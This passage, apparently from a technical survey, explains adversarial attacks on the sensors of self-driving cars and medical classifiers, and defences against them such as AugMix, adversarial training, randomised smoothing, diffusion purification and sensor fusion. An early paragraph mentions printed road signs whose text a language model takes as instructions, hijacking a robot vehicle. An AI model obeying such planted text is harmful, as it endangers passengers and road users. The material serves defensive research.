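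Both attacks require someone to reach the car and tamper with its camera. Someone with that access could simply cover the lens, though a driver or the car's own checks might detect that sooner. Accidental scratches are probably more common than either attack.

Some signs exploit a different failure, in which a language model reads their words as instructions. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports that such signs succeeded more than 87% of the time in physical tests on a robot vehicle.

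### False echoes and mirrors

An attacker can make a lidar measure the wrong distance, even though lidar doesn't depend on colour or printed patterns the way a camera does. Lidar calculates distance by multiplying half the echo time by the speed of light. If an attacker's pulse reaches the sensor 67 nanoseconds before the true echo, the lidar may record a point 10 metres too close. Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, which makes it harder for an attacker to place false points accurately.

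A mirror can cause lidar errors without any electronics. Suppose it stands 20 metres from the car and reflects the laser onto a wall 10 metres to the side. The lidar assumes the light travelled in a straight line, so it places the wall 30 metres ahead and may record nothing where the mirror is. If the reflected light goes into open space, the lidar may receive no echo. *MirrorGuard* (2026) proposes a defence against mirror attacks.

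A car with both cameras and lidar can compare their readings, so an attacker may have to fool both. This may still be possible. *MirrorGuard* cites research by Cao and colleagues on objects meant to be invisible to both sensors. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of security problems in vehicle vision, also draws on attacks against both kinds of sensor.

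### Whether component tests overstate the danger

Most of this research tests a classifier, a detector or a camera, and researchers disagree about how much such tests reveal about a complete car. For attacks that hide signs, the evidence favours those who doubt that the results carry over, because nearly all the published attacks failed on commercial cars, and a car that remembers signs needs only one good view. An attacker could also cause the same harm more easily by removing or covering the sign. The main advantage of computed stickers is that people still see a normal stop sign and may not report it.

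In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri argue that perception errors usually spread to other parts of the system. Planning and control software acts on the detector's output with little human oversight, and combining sensors or planning a path can make the error worse. They expect the risk to grow as manufacturers adopt systems in which a single network turns camera images into driving decisions, because these systems have fewer separate stages that might catch a mistake.

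Their argument is more convincing for false objects and wrong distances than for hidden signs. A fake sign may need to fool the car only once, and a false obstacle can trigger hard braking before a human driver has time to intervene. When Wang and colleagues transferred SIB to other public detectors, they estimated a success rate over a full approach of 64.2% for fake signs and 12.4% for hidden ones. But they didn't test fake signs on the four cars, so the 64.2% is not a measured rate for commercial vehicles.

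Products also change faster than researchers can test them. Keen Lab's result applies to the Autopilot software of 2019, when Tesla's cars still had radar. An update could fix an old weakness or introduce a new one, so test results soon stop being good evidence, whether the attack succeeded or failed.

Independent tests on commercial cars are scarce. Wang and colleagues found six earlier studies that hid or faked signs in the physical world. Only two of these included a commercial car, and each used one model and made a single attempt per test. Wang and colleagues did three runs per sign, which took more than two hours for each car. They estimate that 30 runs would take at least ten hours, during which the daylight would change too much for a fair comparison.

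They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by the five brands on their list, but they tested only one model from each of four of those brands. Different models from one brand may use different cameras or software, so the true share could be much smaller.

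## Training classifiers to withstand noise

The simplest way to make a classifier handle noisy images better is noise augmentation. The training program adds random noise to each picture, keeps the correct label, and draws new noise each time the picture is used. This takes almost no extra computation, but a network can adapt to one kind of distortion and become worse at handling others. For example, the network that Ford and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise lost accuracy on foggy images. Later methods train on a much wider mix of distortions.

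### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, build each training picture out of several distorted copies of the original. The program works as follows:

1. Pick one to three simple operations at random, such as a rotation, a sideways shift or a cut in the number of brightness levels, and apply them in turn to the original. Do this three times to get three distorted copies.
2. Average the copies with random weights that add up to 1.
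3. Average the result with the original, again with a random weight.
4. Repeat the first three steps to get a second altered picture.
5. Train the network on the original picture and its label, with a penalty if its answers to the original and the two altered pictures differ.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100, and its values in the three copies are 120, 60 and 180. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 114. If the original then gets a weight of 0.4 and the average gets 0.6, the final value is 108.4. A long chain of distortions can ruin a picture, but mixing in the original keeps it recognisable.

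The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the class probabilities for the three pictures and M is their average, it is

JS = ⅓ [KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) + KL(p₃‖M)]

where KL(p‖M) is the sum of p · ln(p/M) over the classes. The penalty is zero if the three answers are identical. If a two-class network gives "dog" probabilities of 90%, 80% and 40%, the average is 70% and the penalty is 0.11.

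Each part of the method helps. On CIFAR-10 photographs with the standard 15 corruptions, one network's error rate was 26.9% with ordinary training. It fell to 17.0% with random chains of operations, 13.1% when mixing was added, and 11.2% when the penalty was added too. On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6% to 68.4%. (Hendrycks and Dietterich reported a lower figure for an ordinary ResNet-50, 76.7%.) With AugMix, ResNet-50 improved on all 15 corruptions, including fog, and its error rate on clean photographs fell from 23.9% to 22.4%.

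Others have since improved on the CIFAR-10 results. In August 2025, the best entry on RobustBench's leaderboard for corrupted CIFAR-10 images classified 92.78% of corrupted images and 96.56% of clean ones correctly.

### Why the gains fade on unfamiliar damage

Hendrycks and colleagues left noise, blur, contrast and brightness out of AugMix's operations so that ImageNet-C would still test unfamiliar damage. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that leaving them out isn't enough. Overlaying copies of a picture shifted sideways produces an effect much like motion blur. Networks trained on such mixtures did much better on motion blur than an ordinary network, although no training picture contained any. Training on colour changes didn't help. Motion blur was also among the corruptions on which AugMix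 brought the largest improvement.

To test this more widely, Mintun and colleagues needed a measure of how similar two distortions are. They described each distortion by the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network. For each training method, they drew 100,000 random distortions and recorded how close the nearest one came to the average of a given corruption:

distance = min over a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

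Here f is the description, a is a distortion from the training method, and c is a version of the corruption. The study did this for all 512 combinations of nine basic operations. The rank correlation between the distance and the network's error rate was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, with brightness among the exceptions. Networks therefore usually did better on corruptions that resembled something in their training.

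Mintun and colleagues then built a new benchmark from corruptions very different from the 15 in ImageNet-C. Training methods designed for robustness did significantly worse on it than on ImageNet-C, though some still beat ordinary training. A good score on ImageNet-C therefore gives only limited assurance that a classifier will cope with a dirty lens or failing sensor whose effects resemble nothing in the benchmark.

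In the same work, Mintun and colleagues trained classifiers on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur. The error rate on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it. A manufacturer could therefore include many kinds of damage in small amounts, though it is difficult to know which ones to include.

### Adversarial training

Random distortions rarely include the most damaging one. Adversarial training searches for it, and Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a single formula:

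min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x is a training image with label y, δ is a perturbation within the budget ε, L is the loss and E is the average over the training data. The inner part looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer part looks for the weights that keep even this worst loss low. In practice, the program alternates between the two:

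1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on each image against the network as it currently stands.
3. Calculate the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Keep the perturbations fixed and move the weights in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. Go on to the next batch and compute new perturbations, because the old ones were tailored to the old weights.

In the panda-and-gibbon example, the linear classifier's score for a panda was 3, and the worst change of one brightness step lowered it by 5.9, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The loss on the clean picture is only 0.05, so ordinary training has little left to correct. The loss on the altered picture is 2.95, and training can reduce it only by shrinking the sum of the absolute weights relative to the score.

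### The balance between clean and attacked images

Adversarial training in this form uses only altered images. TRADES, a loss function that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates accuracy from stability:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how far an attack can move the network's answer from the one it gave on the clean image, whether or not that answer was right. The weight β sets how much this movement counts. Here are two imaginary two-class networks:

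| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class, clean image | 90% | 75% |
| Probability of the true class, attacked image | 60% | 70% |
| Ordinary loss | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Movement under attack (KL) | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Total with β = 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Total with β = 5 | 1.24 | 0.32 |

With β = 0.5, training would favour network A, which is more confident on clean images. With β = 5, it would favour network B, whose predictions change less under added noise.

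### What adversarial training costs

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the compute for a training step with a ten-step attack at about nine times that of an ordinary step. A rough count gives a similar figure. If passing an image through the network takes one unit of compute, calculating the slopes for the weights takes about two more, so an ordinary training step takes about three. An attack step takes about two, because it needs slopes only for the pixels. Ten attack steps plus a TRADES update on the clean and altered images take about 26 units, nearly nine times as many as an ordinary step.

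Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. In the AugMix paper's tests on CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks got 17.3% of clean images wrong on average, compared with 5.4% for ordinary networks and 5.1% for networks trained with AugMix. The gap has narrowed a great deal since those 2019 results, mostly through the use of far more data and computation.

### The best results so far

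The usual test on CIFAR-10, described in *RobustBench* (2020), allows each pixel value to change by up to 8/255. On 2 April 2026, a network published by Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024 still led the RobustBench leaderboard, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. It is a WideResNet with 94 layers. A related network with 82 layers has 316 million weights, a large number for sorting 32-by-32-pixel images into ten classes.

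The network also trained on 300 million pictures made by image generators. RobustBench doesn't count these as extra data, presumably because the generators were trained on CIFAR-10 itself.

The second-place entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to the same network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to that operation reduced this to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's score.

Accuracy is much lower with more classes. In April 2026, the best RobustBench entry for CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size in 100 classes, was 75.22% accurate on clean images and 42.66% accurate under attack.

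### How much more data and computation could help

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether sheer scale would solve the problem. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E does not. The exponent β is unrelated to the TRADES weight. In the full version, B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic pictures resemble real ones.

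According to the formula, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more data with the same computing budget, was about one percentage point more robust.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic pictures of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The record network used a little over 10²¹. The prediction is a guess because it extrapolates across almost nine powers of ten, and it covers only one family of networks on one small dataset. Even so, today's methods seem unlikely to reach 90% with only somewhat more computation.

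Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members label the 2,629 attacked test images that the record network got wrong. Assuming people would label all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attack had made the original label a poor description of the picture, in some cases by making the picture ambiguous. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, for example when a horse now looked like another animal.

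Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the people's to 96.46%, so part of the missing robustness comes from a flaw in the test. At 32 by 32 pixels, a change of 8/255 per value, computed against a robust network, can be enough to make the image show a different animal.

The match between the two 90% figures may be a coincidence. Three people who work on the problem are a small and unusual sample. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions of these pictures, so the attack accounts for only about two thirds of their errors. The attack was aimed at the network, and perturbations aimed at the people might have fooled them more often.

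### Why protection doesn't carry over to other changes

A network trained against one norm can remain weak against another. In a linear classifier, the sum of the absolute weights sets the worst shift only under an L-infinity budget. Under an L2 budget, the worst shift is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Take two classifiers for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values:

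| Weights | Worst shift, L-infinity budget of 8/255 | Worst shift, L2 budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A weight of 1 on a single value | 0.031 | 0.5 |
| A weight of 1/3,072 on every value | 0.031 | 0.009 |

The two are equally robust under the L-infinity budget, so adversarial training with that budget favors neither. But the first is 55 times more sensitive under the L2 budget, because an attacker can put the whole change into the one value that matters. The handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues had this kind of weakness and did badly when random pixels turned black.

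Adversarial training within a budget also doesn't require a network to resist larger changes, and most fog and blur changes pixels by far more than 8/255. In the AugMix tests, adversarially trained networks misclassified 27.2% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, only slightly fewer than the 29.0% for ordinary networks, while networks trained with AugMix misclassified 12.5%. Corruption raised the adversarially trained networks' error rate by only about 10 percentage points, compared with 24 for ordinary networks, but the adversarially trained networks made many more errors on clean images.

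### Training for random noise only

Worst-case (adversarial) training may be unnecessary if random noise is the only concern. Training on one random perturbation per image takes about as much computation as ordinary training, and in the PRBench comparison it gave better overall accuracy than adversarial training except in much heavier noise.

The variant that picks the most damaging of 20 random perturbations seems inefficient. By the same rough count as before, 20 trial passes and one training step take 23 units, nearly as much as a ten-step attack. Since the variant gives no protection against AutoAttack, only its accuracy in random noise could justify the extra computation.

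### Medical images

Adversarial training has received more attention than any other defence in medical imaging, according to Dong and colleagues. It also works for tasks other than diagnosis, such as outlining a tumour, if the loss function fits the task. Whether a hospital should use it depends on how often its images are altered or damaged, because adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean scans.

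The retinal-scan results of Mouton and colleagues give a rough idea. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 10.3 points on clean scans and raised it by 59 points on attacked ones. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than 10.3/(10.3 + 59), or 15%, of the scans. No hospital faces anything like that. (An insurer might still accept the trade, since a fraudster picks the cases that pay.)

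For accidental damage, where the gain was 33 points, the threshold is 24% of images. Poor images may well be that common in a busy screening clinic, but a method like AugMix might bring much of the gain without the loss on clean scans.

Hospitals also have too little data to reproduce the CIFAR-10 record, because a generator trained on a few thousand scans may not produce millions of useful new ones.

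The attack budget must also be chosen carefully. If a faint tumour is five brightness steps lighter than the surrounding tissue, an attack with a budget of 8/255 can erase it completely. Adversarial training would then teach the network to report a tumour in a scan that no longer shows one. Bartoldson and colleagues saw early signs that attacks during training can create invalid images like this.

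### Lidar detectors retrained on corrupted scans

In driving, most of this work targets weather and sensor faults. Han, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, retrained two lidar detectors, PointRCNN and SECOND. They paired each clean scan with a copy corrupted by missing or extra points, noise, rain or snow. They then ran seven existing detectors on both versions and trained first on the pairs where the outputs changed least. They also shrank the two retrained detectors to make them faster.

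| Average precision for cars on KITTI | PointRCNN, clean | PointRCNN, corrupted | SECOND, clean | SECOND, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 80.65% | 61.03% | 81.61% | 62.17% |
| Full-size detector, retrained on clean and corrupted scans | 80.01% | 64.73% | 78.02% | 67.84% |
| Smaller detector, retrained on sorted scans | 80.04% | 64.35% | 79.05% | 67.10% |

Plain retraining did slightly better on corrupted scans than the full method, so the corrupted data probably account for most of the gain. The full method was more efficient, as its smaller PointRCNN took 20% less time per scan and used 54% less memory. Sorting the data does seem to help by itself, since a full-size PointRCNN reached 67.12% on corrupted scans with sorted data and 64.86% with the same data in random order.

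Some results were much weaker than the averages. On a second dataset, ONCE, PointRCNN's score for cars under corruption rose by 15 points within 30 metres but by only 0.02 beyond 50 metres. A car needs about 55 metres to brake from 100 km/h, so the detector barely improved at the distances that matter most to a fast car. SECOND's score for pedestrians on KITTI rose by less than a point on corrupted scans and fell by six on clean ones, so it would perform worse on most days, when scans are clean.

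Training and testing also used the same six kinds of corruption at the same severity. Given what Mintun and colleagues found, the gains may not extend to other kinds of corruption. Han and colleagues say they haven't tested in real bad weather.

### RoboDistill

Song and colleagues built RoboDistill, a detector that combines lidar with camera images. Its image network starts from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network that outlines objects in photographs. Song and colleagues train the image network by corrupting a street image, hiding 75% of it and having the network reconstruct the clean original. To do this, the network has to learn what streets normally look like.

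In simulated rain on KITTI, this pretraining raises the detector's average precision for cars from 56.76% with the unmodified SAM to 86.81%. However, the pretraining had already included this kind of damage.

One of the paper's tables lists results for networks pretrained on one kind of noise and tested on others. It describes the results as reconstruction losses, where lower is better. If that is correct, a network pretrained on Gaussian lidar noise does worst on that same noise (72.0) and better on everything else (54 to 64). The same odd pattern appears for Gaussian camera noise. It seems more likely that the description is wrong and higher numbers are better. In that case, the table shows that the pretraining loses much of its benefit on unfamiliar noise.

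The added parts also slow the system from 10.8 frames a second to 3.0 on a powerful data-centre chip. At 100 km/h, a car would travel about 9 metres between results instead of 2.6. A version built on a smaller image network runs at 5.8 frames a second and loses less than two points in simulated rain, snow and fog, so it is the more plausible choice for a car.

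## Protection when the model is running

A hospital that buys a finished classifier usually can't retrain it, but it can control which images the classifier receives and how its answers are used. In randomised smoothing, for example, a program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Unlike adversarial training, this method comes with a proof of robustness to small changes in the image.

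### Why a vote gives a guarantee

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out how much an image can be changed without changing the vote. Suppose the classes are "healthy" and "ill", the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network labels a share p of the noisy copies "healthy". An attacker who adds a perturbation δ to the original image shifts every noisy copy by δ. The vote stays "healthy" if the network still labels more than half of the shifted copies "healthy".

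The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it has to cover the worst possible network. That network labels a share 1 − p of the original cloud "ill", and it uses this label where points are rare in the original cloud but common in the moved one. With Gaussian noise, those are the points furthest in the direction of δ. The worst network is therefore a linear classifier whose flat boundary is at right angles to δ.

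That boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the original image. After the move, the share of copies on the "healthy" side is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 size of the perturbation. The share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than the certified radius

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58. A perturbation of size 0.3 can reduce the "healthy" share from 99% to no lower than 87%, and one of size 0.5 to no lower than 63%. The majority changes only when the share falls below 50%.

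This is the half-space formula again, but here it gives a guarantee instead of an estimate. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so the underlying network may still have an error much closer to the image. Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these shares alone. With more than two classes, the formula becomes R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the top label and the runner-up.

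### What a radius of 0.58 covers

A change of one brightness step (1/255) to all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image has an L2 size of about 1.52, which is outside the guaranteed radius of 0.58. If the attacker can change every value, that radius covers changes of only about 0.4 of a step to each. The guarantee is more useful against changes concentrated in fewer values. For example, it covers any change of up to 14 steps to 100 of them.

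Larger images can tolerate more noise before their content disappears, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes more of the noise. If an image is four times as wide and high, σ and the radius can be about four times as large. But the L2 size of the change from shifting every value by one step is also four times as large, so the protection per pixel stays about the same.

### The cost in computation and accuracy

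Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the network's most common label and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for p, with at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph.

The number of copies limits the radius even if the network gives all of them the same label. After n identical labels, the lower limit for p is 0.001^(1/n).

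| Copies, all with the same label | Lower limit for p | Largest radius with σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 0.95 |

A radius of 1.52 would take about 12 billion copies at this noise level, or five months of computing per photograph. Adding more noise increases the radius with much less computing, but the network then has to classify noisier pictures. The vote's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs fell from 67% with σ = 0.25 to 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1.0, even though the researchers had trained each network on noisy images.

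The classifier doesn't need a certificate for every prediction. With σ = 0.25, a vote among 100 noisy copies of an image took 0.15 seconds and was 65% accurate. That delay hardly matters for a medical scan, but a car at 100 km/h travels about 4 metres in that time.

### Removing the noise before the vote

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, recovered much of the lost accuracy by cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model before classifying it. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, is trained to predict an original picture x from a mix of the picture and random noise, √α · x + √(1−α) · noise.

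Dividing the mixture by √α gives the original picture plus noise with a standard deviation of √((1−α)/α). The program picks the α that matches the noise in the vote. For σ = 0.5 on the diffusion model's pixel scale, α is 0.8. The diffusion model removes the noise in a single step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Neither network needs retraining. The proof still applies because it holds for any classifier, including a denoiser and a classifier joined together.

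| Noise level σ | Unaltered photographs | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1.5 | Certified at radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 38.1% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 35.5% | 13.1% |

The "certified" columns give the share of ImageNet photographs that the vote classified correctly with at least the column's radius. The best earlier method certified 57% at radius 0.5. At radius 3.0, however, a specially trained network reached 23.4%, compared with 13.1% here. The classifier also had the advantage of training on more photographs.

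Speed is a bigger obstacle than accuracy. Carlini and colleagues report a running time of 1.5 seconds per image on a data-centre chip. At that rate, processing the 10,000 noisy copies needed for one certificate would take about four hours. Later work, such as *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), uses many denoising steps and adapts them to the image, with a proof that covers this adaptation.

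### Purification without a proof

Diffusion purification also adds noise and removes it, but it doesn't use a vote or provide a certificate. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version called DiffPure, which adds a moderate amount of noise to the image, removes it in many small steps and passes the result to an existing classifier.

DiffPure adds noise to the image to drown out the perturbation. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as the noise increases. Too much noise also destroys the object in the picture, so the method needs an intermediate amount. Under AutoAttack, DiffPure's robust accuracy was up to 5.44 percentage points higher than that of adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, and up to 7.68 points higher on ImageNet. Its many denoising steps make it too slow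 for real-time use.

Later tests suggest that these figures were too high. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), existing attacks had failed against diffusion purification because the gradient vanished or exploded, the calculation needed too much memory, and the noise changed on every run. These are the usual conditions for gradient masking. *ADBM* (2024) also found the earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient and instead used PGD with the full gradient, averaged over many random runs.

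*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purifiers in a setting where randomness no longer protected them. It concluded that they rely on randomness to evade attacks and can't remove perturbations. Randomness still gives some protection in practice because a real attacker can't predict the random numbers, but an attacker can average over them, as the attack on the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence did.

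Purification can also look stronger than it is when the attacker uses a common shortcut, calculating the gradient as if the cleaning step left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this works against JPEG compression and simple blurring, which change an image little, but poorly against diffusion models, which noticeably change even clean images. Some of Nie and colleagues' comparisons used this shortcut, including one that put DiffPure 11.31 points ahead of earlier purifiers on CIFAR-10. Part of that lead may come from using an attack poorly suited to DiffPure.

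The lowest scores come from DiffBreak, an attack that Kassis and colleagues published in 2025. It makes smooth, low-frequency changes that a denoiser tends to leave in place. *TARO* (2026) reports that the attack reduced the accuracy of both one-step denoising and a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. These results aren't directly comparable with the original claims because DiffBreak limits how different the altered picture looks, not how much each pixel changes. The results also don't contradict the certificates, which apply to a vote and only to changes within the certified radius.

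*TARO* reports that its own purifier remains much more robust under DiffBreak. DiffPure also looked strong when its designers tested it, so *TARO*'s result needs an independent test. For now, purification may make an attack harder, but a hospital or car maker shouldn't treat it as a guarantee.

### Could cleaning remove or invent a lesion?

Carlini and colleagues added heavy noise (σ = 1.0) to ordinary photographs, then compared removing it in a single step with removing it in many. The single step produced blurry but mostly faithful pictures. Many steps produced sharper pictures with invented details, and some of these pictures showed something different from the original. Each step adds fresh noise, which destroys information, and the model replaces it with details typical of its training images.

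The fresh noise seems to be an important cause, because a method with many steps but no fresh noise did better than one with a single step. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy at σ = 1.0 rose from 35.8% to 53.8%.

A scan could lose a small lesion in the same way. Suppose a lesion in a greyscale scan is 10 by 10 pixels and five brightness steps lighter than the tissue around it. Its L2 size is 10 × 5/255, or about 0.20. Noise with σ = 0.25 has a standard deviation of 64 brightness steps. If half the scans had such a lesion, even an ideal reader who knew its exact shape and position would be right only 65% of the time when judging from one noisy copy whether it was there. A denoiser trained mostly on healthy scans would then tend to replace the lesion with healthy tissue.

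The certificate can guarantee this error instead of preventing it. If the vote labels a healthy scan "healthy" with a certified radius of 0.58, it must give the same label after any change with an L2 size below 0.58, including the appearance of this lesion. A hospital that wants to use smoothing should compare the certified radius with the L2 size of the smallest lesion it needs to find. For any denoiser, it should also have radiologists compare scans before and after cleaning, both with and without small lesions.

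### Detecting altered images

Software can also try to recognise altered images and reject them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2026), a preprint without peer review, tested a detector called NoiseCAM on German traffic signs. NoiseCAM makes a coarse map and a pixel-by-pixel map of the image areas that influenced the classifier's answer, then subtracts the second from the first. The remainder should be close to zero for a normal image and large for an attacked one.

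NoiseCAM flags a sign as attacked if its score is higher than the median score for signs with random noise. The sign classifier was 90.3% accurate on clean images. Across FGSM attacks of four strengths, between 51.8% and 52.9% of NoiseCAM's decisions were correct. The other reported figures imply that about half the test images were attacked, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

About 53% of the detector's decisions were correct, although the preprint's abstract describes this figure as the share of adversarial images identified. The detector found 45.2% of the images altered by the weakest attack and only 32.3% of those altered by the strongest, even though the strongest attacks fooled the classifier more than 90% of the time. The signs were only 32 by 32 pixels, which may have made the maps less useful. Performance was best for a few signs with simple, bold designs, such as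 "no passing", and worse than chance for "road work" and "keep left".

A simple check of the classifier's confidence worked better than NoiseCAM, with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.83 compared with 0.52 to 0.53. It caught more than 90% of the attacked signs, but its overall accuracy was 57.1% to 67.1%. If half the images were attacked, it must also have flagged at least 56% of the signs that weren't attacked. FGSM is an easy test for this check as well, because it isn't designed to produce confident mistakes. The PGD attacks on medical classifiers left them fully confident in their wrong answers.

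An attacker who knows about a detector can account for it when searching for an image that fools the classifier. Each step then raises the classifier's loss and lowers the detector's score, and the attacker keeps only images that get past both. If the detector doesn't provide a usable gradient, the attacker can train a substitute for it. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. A detector may still force the attacker to change the image more, but testing with attacks that ignore the detector can't measure how much more.

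False alarms are also a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 signs is altered, and a detector catches 90% of altered signs but flags 5% of normal ones. Among 100,000 signs, it would raise nine correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones, too many for a car to brake at each.

### Declining to answer

Many medical systems check image quality before making a diagnosis. This can stop blurred or dark images, though patients in Thai clinics had to make extra journeys when their photographs were rejected. A quality check offers little protection against an adversarial perturbation, because the altered image can be just as sharp and well lit as the original.

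With randomised smoothing, a program can also decline to label an image because the winning label's lead is too small to trust. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, the program declined to label 12% of photographs when it used 100 noisy copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. If the same rates held for medical scans, a hospital with 1,000 scans a day would send about 120 to a doctor when using 100 copies per scan, and about 10 when using 10,000. The extra computing would probably cost less than the doctor's time.

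Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this rule with a perturbation that splits the vote almost evenly. The certificate rules out a wrong label within the radius, but it doesn't stop the attacker from making the program decline to answer. This would be of little use to the cheat in the insurance example, because the claim would go to a human reviewer, but in a hospital it would waste staff time.

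Referring scans to a person works well against invisible perturbations because the person still sees the right diagnosis in the altered scan, but it is hard to know which scans to refer. A car has less time for a referral, so its software also needs a safe automatic response, such as slowing down early.

### Checking cameras against lidar

A car with both cameras and lidar can rely more on one sensor when the other gives poor data. MambaFusion, a detector described by Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *MambaFusion*, makes this choice separately for each cell in its map of the ground. It estimates a camera weight g from signs such as the number of lidar points in the cell, and a variance for each sensor that shows how uncertain its data are. The combined value is

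(g · C/σ_C² + (1 − g) · L/σ_L²) / (g/σ_C² + (1 − g)/σ_L²)

where C and L are the camera and lidar features, and σ_C² and σ_L² are their variances. If g is 0.5 and the camera's variance is four times the lidar's, the camera contributes 20% and the lidar 80%. Training also included random sensor dropout, so that the detector could learn to work without one of them.

Narayanan and colleagues tested the detector on nuScenes-C, the corrupted version of the nuScenes driving data, and compared it with RoboFusion, an earlier system that also uses both sensors:

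| mAP on nuScenes-C | RoboFusion | MambaFusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 69.9 | 74.9 | +5.0 |
| Camera noise (average of three kinds) | 65.8 | 74.2 | +8.4 |
| Lidar noise (average of three kinds) | 62.7 | 67.2 | +4.5 |
| Narrowed lidar view | 39.5 | 46.0 | +6.5 |
| Rain | 67.6 | 69.3 | +1.7 |
| Fog | 67.0 | 66.5 | −0.5 |
| Snow | 67.1 | 65.2 | −1.9 |

MambaFusion scores five points higher than RoboFusion on clean data, so if its lead is smaller under corruption, it has lost more points than RoboFusion. It loses fewer points than RoboFusion with camera noise, about the same number with lidar noise, and more in rain, fog and snow. Averaged over all the corruptions, the two systems lose almost the same share of their clean scores (8.55% and 8.58%). RoboFusion's figures come from its own paper, so nobody ran the two systems side by side.

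Lidar noise does more damage than camera noise because lidar measures distance directly, while a camera can only estimate it. MambaFusion kept 85.2% of its clean mAP without camera data, but only 67.3% without lidar.

The positions measured by the different sensors also have to match. If vibration or heat turns a camera by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears to shift by almost 0.9 metres. MambaFusion includes a component that learns to correct such shifts. With the cameras turned by one degree and moved 10 centimetres, this component reduced the drop in the nuScenes Detection Score from 5.3 to 3.2 points.

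Fog is harder to handle because it degrades both sensors at once, especially at long range. Even in clean data, MambaFusion's mAP falls from 80.0 within 20 metres to 56.0 beyond 30 metres. Ding and colleagues built a network to use whatever information survives in each sensor. It separates information that both sensors provide, such as an object's position and size, from information that only one provides. It then combines three sub-networks, designed for damage to the camera, the lidar or both, and gives more weight to the most reliable. This can help if fog removes different information from each sensor, but not if neither detects a pedestrian.

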